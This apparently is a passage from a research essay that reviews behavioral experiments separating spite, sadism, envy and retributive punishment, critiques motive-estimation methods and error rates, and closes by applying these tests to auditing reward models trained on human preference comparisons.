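| The harm turns out to be an accident | Still harms | Stops, or does much less | Does less, but may still punish carelessness |
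| The target will never learn of the penalty | Loses interest, unless the penalty hurts anyway | Continues if the loss is enough, stops if the offender has to understand it | Stops, unless other people will hear of it |
| The penalty already matches the wrong | Wants more | Stops | Adds more only if that would prevent more wrongs |

How a sadist treats secrecy depends on whether the victim would suffer without knowing about the penalty. A woman who never checks her bank account will not suffer from a secret fine, but she would feel a slap even if she didn't know the reason for it. *What Motivates Direct and Indirect Punishment?* uses a similar scheme, in which people who want retribution match the punishment to the seriousness of the offense, while people who want deterrence consider other things, such as whether anyone will see the punishment.

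### Punishing in secret

Deterrence and retribution usually go together, since a punishment that teaches an offender a lesson also hurts. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) separated them by letting people punish offenders who would never find out they had been punished, and so could not learn a lesson from it.

The 111 punishers, all men and about 23 years old on average, played a game in Zurich with two other people, a bystander and a trustee. The punisher and the bystander each had 5 Swiss francs and could entrust them to the trustee. The experimenters multiplied whatever the trustee received by a whole number from 2 to 6. The trustee then returned 0%, 25% or 50% of the money to one of the two, while a computer decided the return to the other. The punisher then got another 5 francs and could spend any part of it to reduce the trustee's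 payoff. Every 10 centimes spent reduced the payoff by 20 centimes.

Each man played 54 of these games, every one with new partners, so he had no future dealings with a trustee to protect. Besides the size of the return, Crockett and colleagues varied three things:

- **The victim.** The trustee's own decision affected either the punisher or only the bystander.
- **Secrecy.** In open punishment, the trustee received a written message about it. In hidden punishment there was no message, and the trustee could not work out what had happened, because he did not know how much money had come in and the same final sum could arise in many ways.
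- **Responsibility.** In the control games, the computer decided both returns, so the trustee was not to blame for either.

The punishers had to pass a quiz on the difference between open and hidden punishment before they started. One game was chosen at random for real payment.

The control games were necessary because spite and envy can also make people punish in secret. Under the formula u = m − σo, anyone with σ above one half gains by spending 10 centimes to destroy 20, whatever the trustee did. An envious person would punish more after a low return, because it leaves the trustee further ahead, but would not care whether the trustee or the computer had chosen that return. Someone who cares about the wrongdoing should punish a low return more when the trustee chose it than when the computer did.

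The table gives effect sizes, in Cohen's d, for how often people punished. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| Comparison | Punisher was the victim | Bystander was the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Open punishment, unfair returns against fair ones | 1.08 | 0.89 |
| Hidden punishment, unfair returns against fair ones | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Extra hidden punishment of unfair returns when the trustee, not the computer, chose them | 0.53 | 0.52 |

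People paid to punish in secret, and did so more when the trustee was to blame. They punished more often and spent more when the trustee would find out. They cared less about a stranger's loss than their own. When the bystander was the victim, the difference in the amount they spent on hidden punishment fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052).

The experiment was not about sadism, but in a few cases punishers fined trustees who had returned half the money, the fairest return available. They spent about as much on these fines in secret as in the open. A sadist should prefer to fine openly, because a trustee who doesn't know about a fine cannot be upset by it. These fines look more like spite than sadism, although a real difference between secret and open spending could easily go unnoticed in so few cases.

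Secret punishment may also originate in deterrence. Krasnow and colleagues (2016) describe the hypothesis that people who punish on behalf of strangers are using a psychology that evolved to deter mistreatment of themselves. Such a psychology works well on average in the conditions that shaped it, but can look irrational in unusual ones, such as a one-time laboratory game with secret fines.

If evolution gave people a real desire to see cheats lose, then they value that loss, whatever purpose the desire once served. But if a punisher acted in anger without taking the secrecy into account, the fine was a mistake, and it no more shows what the punisher valued than Lee Sedol's losing moves show that he wanted to lose. The quiz makes such a mistake less likely but can't rule it out.

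Afterwards, the men rated their own motives on a five-point scale. Deterrence averaged 3.06 and retribution 1.75. Men who rated deterrence higher tended to spend more on open punishment than on hidden punishment (a correlation of 0.42). But men who rated retribution higher did not tend to spend more on secretly punishing deliberate unfairness (a correlation of 0.02). Crockett and colleagues suggest that people may lack insight into retributive motives or prefer not to disclose them.

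The published significance levels fit a sample of about 45 men, not 111, perhaps because many of the others never punished. With a sample that small, a true correlation of 0.3 could have gone undetected. Even so, asking raters why they want someone punished seems a poor way to label training data, because deterrence is the answer that sounds best.

### Wanting the offender to understand

Hidden punishment can understate retribution, because some of what people add when they punish openly can be retribution rather than deterrence. Some people who want revenge also want the offender to know what it is for. Peter French, in a book on vengeance, holds that revenge fails if the target never learns the reason. Someone with this view would punish openly without any thought of the future. Crockett and colleagues raise a related possibility, that people punish openly because learning of the punishment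 hurts the offender.

Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein (2020), in *It's Not about the Money. It's about Sending a Message!*, tested whether the offender's understanding matters on its own. They recruited 1,959 people online and paired them to share a dull task, moving 50 sliders on a screen, for equal pay. One partner divided the work but could only leave the other with 40 or 45 of the sliders. The overworked partners did not know about this limit and thought the division was a free choice.

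They could then leave the other person's surprise $1 bonus alone or reduce it by 50 or 90 cents, at no cost to themselves. Only the 50-cent reduction could come with a message. Depending on the group, there was no message, or the message mentioned only the reduction, gave unfairness as the reason, or added that the partner had decided on the reduction.

Without a message, 20% chose the 50-cent reduction and 43% chose 90 cents. In the other three groups together, about a third chose 50 cents. Molnar and colleagues found that people cared about whether the offender understood the reason, and that some who would otherwise have punished harshly accepted a milder penalty so they could explain it. They found very little evidence that people wished merely to inflict suffering. A hope of improving the offender's behavior did not explain the results either, so deterrence may not be the only reason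 for the gap between open and hidden punishment in Zurich.

Hidden punishment is also an uncertain measure of retribution, because retribution is meant to make the wrongdoer suffer, and a trustee who never hears of a fine may not suffer from it. Molnar and colleagues would attribute a secret fine to concern about how money is distributed. That concern cannot fully explain the Zurich results, because people punished less when a computer had produced the same payoffs. But the secret punishers may only have wanted to keep a cheat from profiting, which is a milder wish than wanting him to suffer.

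Findings also differ on how much secrecy affects people's willingness to punish. In three studies, one of them with real money, Nadelhoffer, Heshmati and colleagues found that people were no less likely to punish when the target would never know about it.

Some retributivists, such as the legal philosopher Michael Moore, argue that the deserved suffering of the guilty is a sufficient reason to punish. Moore also argues that people widely share this judgment when they reflect. To test both claims, Bauer and Poama (2020), in *Does suffering suffice?*, described a rape case to about 900 people. They tested whether people thought the outcome was more just when the offender suffered, and whether they thought so when he showed a willingness to make up for the crime.

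They also asked people what the main aim of punishment should be, had them rank five aims, and asked whether offenders deserve to suffer even if nobody benefits. They set a low bar for Moore's claim about what people believe, requiring only that the largest group, not a majority, name suffering as the main aim. The results still counted against that claim, and were mixed on whether suffering suffices. But the men in Zurich paid to punish in secret and rarely admitted to a retributive motive, so surveys may understate retribution.

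A retributive punisher may want the offender to understand that he did wrong, which can help distinguish her from a sadist. If he sincerely admits it, she has part of what she wanted, so she should accept a lighter penalty. A sadist would accept a lighter penalty only if the admission were itself painful enough.

In *A Painful Message*, Aharoni, Simpson and colleagues (2022) used a design that suits this test. They gave 514 US adults summaries of criminal cases that varied in whether the offender suffered and whether the offender understood that they had done wrong. A rater who still wanted more suffering after the offender had suffered and understood this might be a sadist, or might think the crime deserved a heavier penalty.

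### Cruelty toward people who have done nothing

Harming someone known to be innocent is the clearest evidence of sadism, because retribution cannot explain it and deterrence rarely can. Psychologists cannot let volunteers seriously hurt innocent people, so they use substitutes.

Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, asked psychology students to choose between killing live pill bugs, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets and enduring ice water. The bugs had names, such as Muffin, and the killing machine was a modified coffee grinder that made a crunching sound. A hidden barrier kept the bugs safe. Of the 71 students with usable data, 27% chose to kill and another 27% chose to help.

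Students who scored one standard deviation higher on a sadism questionnaire had roughly twice the odds of choosing to kill bugs, after controlling for gender, fear of bugs and the related traits of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The link was not significant without controlling for gender and fear of bugs. Among students with high sadism scores, those who killed bugs reported more pleasure afterwards than those who did not.

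In a second study, 71 students raced to press a button faster than an opponent in another room, and the winner of each round could blast the loser with noise. The opponent was fictitious and always chose no blast. For 32 of the students, blasting took no effort, and the strength of their blasts correlated with sadism at 0.57 and with psychopathy at 0.62. The other 39 had to count letters in nonsense text before each blast, and the number of times they did this correlated with sadism at 0.40 but with psychopathy at only 0.22.

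Buckels and colleagues conclude that only sadists were willing to work to hurt an innocent person. This conclusion is too strong, because the link between sadism and working was not statistically significant once they controlled for gender and the other traits (p = 0.08).

Retribution cannot explain the noise blasts, because the opponent had done nothing. Deterrence might explain a loud first blast, since students chose it before they knew how the opponent would behave. But by the later rounds they had learned that the opponent would not attack, and when they could blast without giving anything up, students with higher sadism scores still chose louder blasts than their first choice would predict. Competitiveness is harder to rule out, because a loud noise might also make a rival play worse in the next round.

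People can also do harm without enjoying it. Lobbestael, Slaoui and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Sadism and Personality Disorders*, describe a bug-grinding experiment in which researchers first gave people either a good or a bad opinion of bugs. Those given a bad opinion killed more bugs but did not enjoy it more. They add that people who score high on sadism questionnaires do not always behave sadistically.

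Many questionnaires mix several kinds of ill will. In *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy*, Siamro and Jordan (2025) used five studies with 1,878 people to develop one that separates them. Counter-empathy means responding to another person's emotion with the opposite one. They distinguish schadenfreude, which is enjoying others' misfortunes, from gluckschmerz, which is feeling bad about their good fortune. They use "affective sadism" for the more active tendency to enjoy making an upset person feel worse or spoiling a happy person's mood.

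The three scores correlated with each other at 0.35 to 0.61, so they overlap but are not the same. Malicious envy correlated more strongly with gluckschmerz (0.66) than with affective sadism (0.47), which should help researchers separate envy from sadism. The questionnaire is less useful for separating sadism from retribution, because none of its 30 statements mentions whether the other person did anything wrong. For example, someone who agrees with the statement that it can be satisfying when someone else gets fired may be thinking of a bully.

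Games with costly punishment avoid this problem, because the experimenter knows how the target behaved. In public goods games, where members of a group pay into a common fund, some people pay to punish those who cooperate. *Understanding the Dark Side of Costly Punishment* argues that this behavior is sadistic aggression, meant to dominate and harm. An experiment with 99 people supported a narrower prediction, that people with sadistic tendencies would be particularly likely to punish cooperators after thinking about their own death.

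### The sadist with an excuse

Sadists are hardest to detect when they hurt only people they can call guilty. For example, a man might spend his evenings looking for people who have cheated or insulted someone online, then publish their names, write to their employers and enjoy their panic. He would look harmless in an experiment with innocent victims because he only targets people he can accuse of something.

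Victor's enjoyment is not enough to identify him as a sadist, because ordinary people may also enjoy seeing a wrongdoer punished. Brain scans would not help much. *The Complicated Psychology of Revenge*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study in which a reward area of the brain was active while people considered revenge on partners who had cheated them. But Crockett and colleagues point out that such areas also respond to rewards people expect to receive much later, and sometimes to unpleasant events.

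Some evidence suggests that ill will can work through a wish to punish. In four studies, Martínez and Maner found that people with higher spite scores were more willing to pay to punish selfishness toward others, and that a desire for retribution statistically accounted for the link.

Someone like Victor may also see guilt where there is none. In *I Like It Because It Hurts You*, Sassenrath, Keller and colleagues (2024) studied 2,653 people, including police officers, and found that those who scored higher on everyday sadism blamed innocent victims more. A researcher who let Victor decide who was guilty might therefore wrongly conclude that he never harms the innocent, so the experimenter has to establish guilt independently.

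One way to tell Victor from Wanda, who believes in retribution, is to see whether he punishes an offender more than the offender deserves. Suppose a thief has taken 10 coins from a stranger, and anyone can pay 1 coin to make the thief lose 2. Wanda thinks the thief deserves to lose 10. Victor values each coin the thief loses at 0.6 coins, and so does Wanda, up to 10. Taking each coin costs them 0.5, so if the penalty is capped at 10, both pay 5 coins to impose all of it. If the rules allow a larger penalty, Wanda still stops at 10, but Victor continues.

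A stricter retributivist, who thinks thieves deserve to lose 20, would also continue. The researcher therefore needs to know what penalty each person considers fair. They could ask, have someone else impose exactly that penalty, and then offer the person the chance to add to it. Wanda should decline, unless she wanted to deliver the penalty herself.

The Psychologist describes an experiment that makes this exception look less serious, since people whose partners lost money by chance felt just as satisfied as people who could punish. Anger can still make an ordinary person exceed their own limit, so going too far once is weaker evidence of sadism than doing it regularly.

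Choices made before the crime reveal more. Let d be the loss the thief deserves, h the loss the thief suffers (up to d), and ρ the weight on punishment. Wanda punishes because an unpunished wrong is bad:

u = m − ρ(d − h).

Victor punishes because he likes it:

u = m + ρh.

After the theft, the two formulas differ only by ρd, which no punishment can change, so Victor and Wanda punish alike up to d. But they disagree about whether the theft should happen. With ρ = 0.6 and d = 10, Wanda pays 5 coins to punish in full and ends up 5 coins worse off than if there had been no theft, so she would pay up to 5 coins to lock the stranger's money away beforehand. Victor also pays 5 coins, but he gets enjoyment worth 6 and ends up 1 ahead, so he would leave the money unlocked even if locking it were free.

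Seeking out offenders is weaker evidence of sadism than refusing to prevent an offense, because police officers and journalists also look for offenders. A detective might even leave money unlocked to catch a habitual thief. The experimenter can rule out this motive by making clear that the thief will have no other chance to steal.

Victor also has less use for proof. Suppose the suspect is guilty with a probability of 60%, and Wanda minds each coin taken from an innocent person at 1.2. Compared with leaving the suspect alone, punishing without more evidence is worth this much to her:

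10 × (0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 1.2) − 5 = −6.2.

She therefore holds back. If she can learn the truth for free, she will punish only a guilty suspect, which is worth 0.6 × (6 − 5) = 0.6 on average, so she wants the evidence. Victor needs only the accusation as an excuse, so punishing at once is worth 6 − 5 = 1 to him. He would turn down free evidence because it would take away his excuse 40% of the time, lowering the average to 0.6.

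Two findings resemble this pattern. Sassenrath and colleagues found that people higher in everyday sadism recalled less about cases of sexual assault, although they may have cared less about the cases. *Punishing the individual or the group for norm violation* linked higher psychopathy to punishing a whole group more than an individual. Someone who wanted only the guilty to suffer would avoid punishing a group that included innocent people.

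Researchers can adapt these tests to comparisons of written answers. A user might ask what to do about a landlord who wrongly kept a deposit. One answer explains how to recover the money, and another explains how to ruin the landlord's reputation. Researchers could change the question so that the landlord has already repaid the deposit with compensation, or so that the user doesn't know whether the landlord or an agent kept it. A rater who still prefers the answer about ruining the landlord's reputation is probably not much concerned with the wrongdoing.

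### Tests that nobody could run

Victor enjoys other people's panic, so he may not care whether a thief loses 10 coins. An experiment to show how far he would go would have to frighten a real person. Researchers could not ethically give him power over a prisoner, tell him falsely that an innocent person had committed a terrible crime, or let a serious crime happen to see whether he would prevent it. Buckels and colleagues used bugs because researchers cannot study human murder in a laboratory.

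Written scenarios can describe extreme cruelty safely, but raters give up nothing by answering and may hide what they want. Lobbestael and colleagues report that around 7% of people in student samples admit to everyday sadism, and warn that the true figure may be higher.

Evidence that doesn't depend on choices or answers is too weak to replace the missing experiments. In *Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy*, Buckels, Williams and colleagues (2023) startled 160 students with puffs of air and bursts of noise while they looked at pictures. Students with higher sadism scores tended to react less, but the correlation was only −0.27. Sadism scores accounted for about 7% of the variation in students' reactions, far too little to identify a sadistic individual by their reaction.

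If Victor never punished people more than they deserved, prevented crimes when he could and waited for proof, he would make the same choices as Wanda. Someone who considers retribution malicious would object to both of them, and anyone else could object only to Victor's enjoyment. A more dangerous man would behave like Wanda when 10 coins were at stake but cruelly when he had a prisoner in his power, so experiments with small stakes could not distinguish him from her.

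## Estimating the motives and judging the error rate

The tests described so far rely on a few revealing choices. But people make mistakes, so a researcher usually has to estimate each person's weights from many choices and then work out how often those estimates are wrong.

### From choices to a weight

Suppose Gina has ten chances to pay 1 coin to destroy 3 of a neighbor's coins, and takes seven of them. Under the spite formula, with τ = 1, the probability that she destroys the coins is

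1 / (1 + e^(−(3σ − 1))).

This equals 0.7 when σ is about 0.62, so 0.62 is the value that makes her choices most likely. Ten choices are too few to estimate σ precisely, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.16 to 1.07. If she had done it 70 times out of 100, the interval would run from 0.47 to 0.76.

Estimating several motives at once takes more work. The researcher chooses a family of formulas, offers people a wide range of payoffs, and fits each formula to their choices, allowing for noise. The researcher then simulates people with known weights, checks that the method recovers those weights, and reports how uncertain the estimate is for each real person.

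Stanley, Zhang and Lewis carried out most of this procedure with 73 unpaid undergraduates in *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), which they have since revised. In each game, one student chose between two options, each of which gave each player a whole-number payoff from 1 to 5. A computer drew the games at random from the 625 possible combinations of four payoffs. The students took turns choosing and predicting what someone else would choose.

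Random payoffs cover every kind of situation, but most of the games provide little information about spite. A selfish player and a spiteful one with σ = 0.5 strictly prefer opposite options in only 24 of the 625 games. In another 100, the selfish player is indifferent and the spiteful one can harm the other player without lowering its own payoff. A set of 60 random games would include about two of the first kind and ten of the second. A researcher interested mainly in spite would do better to offer both kinds more often.

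### Choosing the formula

Stanley and colleagues compared 526 formulas, which they built by switching 17 features on or off. They ranked the formulas by the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = k · ln(n) + 2L,

where L measures how badly the formula predicts the responses, k is the number of parameters and n is the number of responses. Lower is better, and the first term penalizes complicated formulas.

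The winner has seven parameters. Four are weights, and without the exponents it amounts to

u = w·m + v·o − α · max(o − m, 0) − β · max(m − o, 0).

Here w is the weight on one's own payoff and v the weight on the other person's, so a negative v means spite. The other three parameters are exponents on one's own payoff, the other person's payoff, and the gap between them. They let large amounts count for more or less than in proportion to their size. Fehr and Schmidt's formula ranked 292nd, and a formula with only w and v ranked 273rd.

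However, the scoring seems too lenient toward complicated formulas. Stanley and colleagues fitted a separate set of parameters to each of the 73 students, but counted each parameter only once in k. Counting every student's parameters would raise the penalty for each extra parameter in the formula from about 9 points to about 330. Before any penalty, the seven-parameter formula scores 478 points better than the best three-parameter formula, but the penalty for its four extra parameters would then be more than 1,300 points.

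On that stricter count, the three-parameter formula would rank first, nearly tied with a two-parameter formula that includes v but neither α nor β. The three-parameter formula is essentially Fehr and Schmidt's with an exponent added, and has no separate weight for spite. The right penalty may lie in between, since students resemble each other to some extent. But the data support separate spite and comparison terms much less strongly than the published ranking suggests.

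### What a missing term does to the others

If a formula leaves out a motive, the fitting procedure attributes the choices that motive produces to the remaining terms. Stanley and colleagues calculated how much worse the winning formula scores after each of four simplifications. The last column of the table gives examples of mistakes that can result.

| Simplification | Points lost | Possible mistake |
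|---|---|---|
| Leave out v | 442 | A spiteful person looks envious when behind and pleased when ahead |
| Use one weight for being behind and ahead | 233 | An envious person looks partly fair-minded and partly spiteful |
| Use one exponent for everything | 193 | Someone who minds only large gaps seems to mind small ones too |
| Fix w at 1 | 135 | Someone who gives up money for no reason looks generous, spiteful or careless |

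The second row follows from simple algebra. If an envious person has α = 0.5 and β = 0, a formula with a single weight for gaps can reproduce their choices exactly, using a weight of 0.25 on all gaps, v = −0.25 and a slightly higher w. The researcher would then mistake the negative v for evidence of spite.

Including all the terms does not solve the problem. Consider two people:

- Hal is spiteful, with w = 1, v = −0.25, and no concern for who is ahead.
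- Iris is competitive, with w = 0.75, v = 0, α = 0.25 and β = −0.25, so she dislikes being behind and enjoys being ahead.

Iris's utility is 0.75m + 0.25(m − o), which equals m − 0.25o, the same as Hal's. Stanley and colleagues recognize that a single weight on the lead would be redundant, and argue that separate weights for being behind and ahead remove the redundancy. But a person's lead is the amount by which they are ahead minus the amount by which they are behind, so changes in those two weights can still offset a change in the spite weight. Only the exponents can distinguish Hal from Iris, and two of the three exponents are the hardest parameters to estimate.

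### How many choices are enough

To check their method, Stanley and colleagues simulated 73 players who followed a known formula, and tested whether that formula ranked first among the 526 formulas. They tried 4, 28, 52, 76, 100 and 124 games per player. According to the main text, the true formula consistently ranked first with more than 76 games. A figure caption gives the threshold as 16, but they didn't try 16 games, so the main text seems more reliable.

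The difference matters because the experiment may have been close to the limit. Stanley and colleagues report 120 games per student, but they calculated the scores from 6,880 responses, or about 94 per student. That is between 76 and the next number they tested, 100. The simulation also concentrated on the winning formula, so it mainly shows that the method can find a complicated formula when it is true. It does not show that the method would reject a complicated formula if people were simpler.

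Recovering the right formula for a group is also easier than recovering each person's weights. In a separate check, simulated players with random parameters each made 60 choices. The table shows how strongly the estimates correlated with the true values.

| Parameter | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Weight on own payoff (w) | 0.83 |
| Weight on the other's payoff (v) | 0.86 |
| Dislike of being behind (α) | 0.71 |
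| Dislike of being ahead (β) | 0.60 |
| Exponent on own payoff | 0.39 |
| Exponent on the other's payoff | 0.67 |
| Exponent on gaps | 0.37 |

The correlation of 0.86 is high partly because these players differed from each other far more than the students did. If the players' true values of v were spread evenly from −1 to 1, that correlation implies a typical error of about 0.29. The students' estimated values had a standard deviation of only 0.265, so the error for one student could be as large as the differences between students.

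### How many people have antisocial weights

In the revised paper, a third of the choosers had a negative v, and 11% had a negative weight on their own payoff. Stanley and colleagues conclude that malice of this kind "is not rare", at least toward anonymous strangers, and suggest that earlier studies missed it because their formulas could not represent it.

The figure of one third is doubtful. Earlier text of the paper gives 27% in one place and 50.68% in another, and the average weights did not change when 50.68% became 33.33%. Stanley and colleagues also say that 30 choosers remained after they excluded everyone with a negative weight on either payoff. If a third had a negative v and 11% a negative w, at least 40 would have remained, so 50.68% fits better.

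These percentages count everyone whose estimate falls below zero, so they don't measure how many people are spiteful. If every student's true v were zero, errors alone would make about half of the estimates negative. The average estimate was only 0.047, and Stanley and colleagues' check suggests that the method understates v by about that much, which would give some mildly kind people negative estimates.

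Reporting each person's uncertainty would help, because a count of spiteful people hides how much the evidence differs between them. With a typical error of 0.29 and no other information, someone with an estimate of −0.1 has about a 63% chance of a truly negative weight, while someone with an estimate of −0.5 has about a 96% chance.

The students also met the same partners repeatedly and knew how likely they were to meet again. Some may have hurt a partner in retaliation or to influence later rounds, and Stanley and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the spite. They point out that strategy does not explain why people would reduce their own payoffs, but carelessness or a poor fit might.

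### What observers expect

Because the students also predicted each other's choices, Stanley and colleagues could compare what people wanted with what others expected them to want.

| | Dislike of being behind (α) | Dislike of being ahead (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosers' average | 0.015 | 0.26 |
| Observers' initial expectations | 0.20 | −0.035 |

The observers expected people to mind being behind and not to mind being ahead. The choosers' weights suggest the opposite, and 68% of choosers had a β above their α. For example, suppose someone can either take 5 and leave the other person 1, or give both 4. The formula gives a higher score to 4 each with the choosers' average parameters, but to 5 and 1 with the observers'.

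The observers' view resembles that of the economic literature, since Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β never exceeds α, and the average estimates collected by Nunnari and Pozzi follow the same order. Stanley and colleagues think this order is partly an artifact of older studies, which used narrow sets of payoffs and formulas without a separate weight on the other's payoff.

They tested their result with two simpler formulas, one with α = 0.75 and β = 0.25 and the other with these values swapped. The formula with the higher β predicted choices better when w was high and v was low, as most students estimated, while the other did better when w was low and v was high. So the order of α and β depends partly on the other weights, as the example of Hal and Iris suggests. The observers' exponents averaged between 0.85 and 1.08, close to the case in which the weights cannot be separated. The observers'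 pessimism about sharing is therefore better established than the exact reversal of α and β.

A system that started with the observers' expectations would misjudge people who refuse unequal offers. Suppose it assumed that four out of five such people were envious and one was fair-minded, when the true proportions were the reverse. It could correct the mistake by observing what people do when they have more than others, but not by observing more refusals. If fair-minded people share four times as often as envious ones, one act of sharing would bring the odds to even, and a second would make them 4 to 1 in favor of fairness.

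The same system could also miss malice. It would assume that people enjoy being ahead a little, so a competitive person would seem closer to normal than they are. Requiring β to be no larger than α would make it hard for the system to correct this error.

### When few people are spiteful

Even an accurate test makes many false accusations if the motive is rare. Suppose 7% of people are spiteful, roughly the share in Kerschbamer's experiment, and a test gives the right answer for 90% of spiteful people and 90% of everyone else. Among 1,000 people:

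| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiteful | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Not spiteful | 93 | 837 | 930 |
| Total | 156 | 844 | 1,000 |

Only 63 of the 156 flagged people, or about 40%, are spiteful. A company that dropped every flagged rater would mostly drop people who aren't spiteful.

The test would also exaggerate how common spite is, since it flags 15.6% of people when the true figure is 7%. A researcher who knows the error rates can correct for this:

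true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

The corrected share of spiteful people depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If a test flags a third of people and detects 90% of the spiteful ones, a false alarm rate of 10% implies that 29% of people are spiteful, while a rate of 30% implies that fewer than 6% are. This is another reason to be careful about counting negative estimates, because the estimate for a person with no strong feelings can easily fall below zero.

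A second test can help a lot if its errors are independent of the first test's, meaning that once we know a person's true motive, the result of one test doesn't help us predict the result of the other. If the second test is also 90% accurate, it flags about 57 of the 63 spiteful people and 9 of the 93 others flagged by the first test. About 86% of the people flagged by both tests are then spiteful. However, requiring both tests to flag a person misses about 13 of the 70 spiteful people, compared with 7 for the first test alone.

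This improvement disappears if the tests share a confound. Suppose all 93 of the people wrongly flagged as spiteful are competitive. If the second test lets players destroy each other's money from an equal start, those 93 will fail it too, because destroying a rival's money puts them ahead. Each test taken alone is still 90% accurate. But 57 spiteful people and 93 competitive ones now fail both, so 38% of those who fail both are spiteful, slightly less than with one test. A better second test would let players harm a rival without changing who is ahead, such as by moving the rival's parking space.

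Existing measures of spite are probably much less than 90% accurate. Two tests with 90% accuracy and independent errors would have a correlation of about 0.32 in a population where 7% are spiteful. The Cronbach's alpha that Kirchkamp and Mill found for their three measures implies an average correlation of only about 0.04.

### Recognizing helping and hindering

People often judge each other's motives without seeing any payoffs, by watching what someone does. Psychologists model this as inverse planning, which applies the idea of inverse reinforcement learning to how people understand one another. The observer also takes into account how common each motive is:

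P(motive given actions) ∝ P(actions given motive) × P(motive).

Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, used this method to model judgments of helping and hindering. The reward of an agent with a social goal is

reward = ρ × (the other agent's expected reward) − (cost of acting).

ρ is positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer, so it resembles the weight v in the formula for choices about money.

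Twenty adults watched clips of different lengths from 24 animated scenes. In each scene, a large agent and a small one moved around a maze containing a flower and a tree. The small agent wanted to reach one of these, but its moves often failed. The large agent could push it or move a boulder out of its way. The adults judged whether the large agent wanted the flower, wanted the tree, or was trying to help or hinder the small one.

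The model's probabilities correlated with people's judgments at 0.86 for helping and 0.81 for hindering. A model that used only visual cues, such as distance and movement, reached 0.67 and 0.66, and often rated helping and hindering about equally likely. The same push can help or hinder the small agent, depending on where that agent wants to go, so a model needs to infer that goal.

These correlations measure how closely the model's judgments match people's, not how accurately it identifies anyone's motives. If human observers are too pessimistic about sharing, as the students seem to have been, a model that matches their judgments will repeat the mistake. The model also treated wanting an object and hindering as alternatives, so it could not represent an agent that wanted the flower and also enjoyed keeping someone else from it.

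In one scene, the people's judgments and the model's both gave almost equal weight to the possibilities that the large agent was hindering or that it just wanted the flower. A later paper, *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023), has a similar example in which a robot blocks a piece of cheese by standing on a green tile, but might want the tile for itself. In a clearer version, the robot pushes the cheese into a corner and blocks the way to the tile without ever standing on it.

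The relationship between two people also affects what their actions mean. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, added it to inverse planning as a source of discomfort:

cost = physical effort + risk × (1 − I)^γ.

Here I is the intimacy of the relationship, risk is how far an action exposes people to each other, and γ is a shape parameter, not a discount factor. Suppose sharing a burrito bite for bite has a risk of 4, and γ is 1. The discomfort is 3.2 for two coworkers with I = 0.2, but only 0.4 for a couple with I = 0.9. If the food is worth 2 and sharing takes no effort, the couple will share it and the coworkers will not.

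In six experiments with 1,554 participants, Chen and colleagues asked people to interpret everyday situations, including food sharing. People inferred a stronger desire for the food when formal acquaintances shared it than when close partners did. They also took a failure to share as better evidence of not wanting the food when the partners were close. The full model's predictions correlated with people's average judgments at about 0.99 in each of the three pairs of experiments. A model without relationships could not reproduce the differences between close partners and acquaintances.

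Chen and colleagues' distinction between intimacy and concern for others is useful for detecting malice, although they did not study hostile acts. Coworkers may care a great deal about each other's success and still refuse to share a burrito. An observer who overlooked their discomfort with sharing food could mistake the refusal for indifference, or even ill will. Similarly, rough teasing between close friends might look cruel to someone who thought they were strangers.

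### People who hide their motives or change

Inverse planning assumes that people act to get what they want, not to influence what an observer thinks of them. Chandra and colleagues showed how to exploit this assumption with a program that searches for actions that lead an inverse planner to a chosen conclusion. For one animation, the program looked for actions that would make a robot seem helpful in the first half and hostile in the second. The robot pushes a piece of cheese toward a tile as if to help it, then keeps pushing and traps the cheese against a wall.

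The method was developed for storytelling, but a malicious person could use the same strategy and never reveal the second half. Suppose half of the 70 spiteful people in the earlier example behave well whenever they know they are being tested. One test then flags about 32 spiteful people and 93 others, so only 25% of those flagged are spiteful. Counting only people flagged by two independent tests raises this to 75%, but misses 42 of the 70. Further tests of the same kind would not find the people who hide, because they would pass those too.

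Researchers can make motives harder to hide by varying whether people think anyone will see their choices, and by mixing the important choices with many ordinary ones, but neither method is a complete solution. In Vorlaufer's experiment in Namibia, complete anonymity did not produce the most destruction, so more harm in private is not a reliable sign of a hidden motive.

People may also have different motives toward different people. Someone with σ = 0.6 toward one colleague and no spite toward nine others has an average σ of 0.06. A method that estimates one weight per chooser would find almost no spite, although that colleague might be in danger. Stanley and colleagues fitted one set of weights to each chooser across all partners, as Villin and Dimitrakakis did for their simulated agents.

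The alternative is to estimate a general weight for each person and a separate adjustment for each partner or situation. This takes many more choices, and 60 random games were already too few to estimate one weight precisely. A less demanding check is to fit the weights in one setting and use them to predict choices in another, for example with a different partner or without an audience. If the predictions are much worse in the new setting, the researcher should not assume that the weights apply there. The failure alone would not show whether the person had been hiding a motive or had a different one in the new setting.

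## Testing a reward model trained on human comparisons

Training a reward model can weaken a preference that many raters had or produce one that none of them had, so a developer has to test the finished model as well as examine the raters' motives. The laboratory tests used with human volunteers also work fairly well on reward models. An auditor can use the model to score thousands of answers in an afternoon, including advice so cruel that no researcher could let a volunteer act on it.

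### Finding the comparisons where someone could get hurt

The auditor first searches the training data for comparisons in which one answer would leave somebody worse off than the other would. Many comparisons concern recipes, homework or code and have no bearing on malice. A language model can mark the relevant ones, and a person can check a sample of the marked and unmarked comparisons. For each marked comparison, the auditor records the facts that the laboratory tests varied: whether the target had done wrong, whether the target was competing with the user, and whether the target or the user had more.

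The dataset may contain too few relevant comparisons. Suppose a hypothetical dataset of a million comparisons includes 5,000 about harm, of which 4,000 concern people who wronged the user and only 40 concern innocent people who have less than the user. The scores for hurting an innocent person would then depend mostly on how the network generalizes from questions about wrongdoers. If raters chose the harmful answer 36% of the time when the user had less than the other person and 30% when the user had more, the auditor would need about 960 comparisons of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

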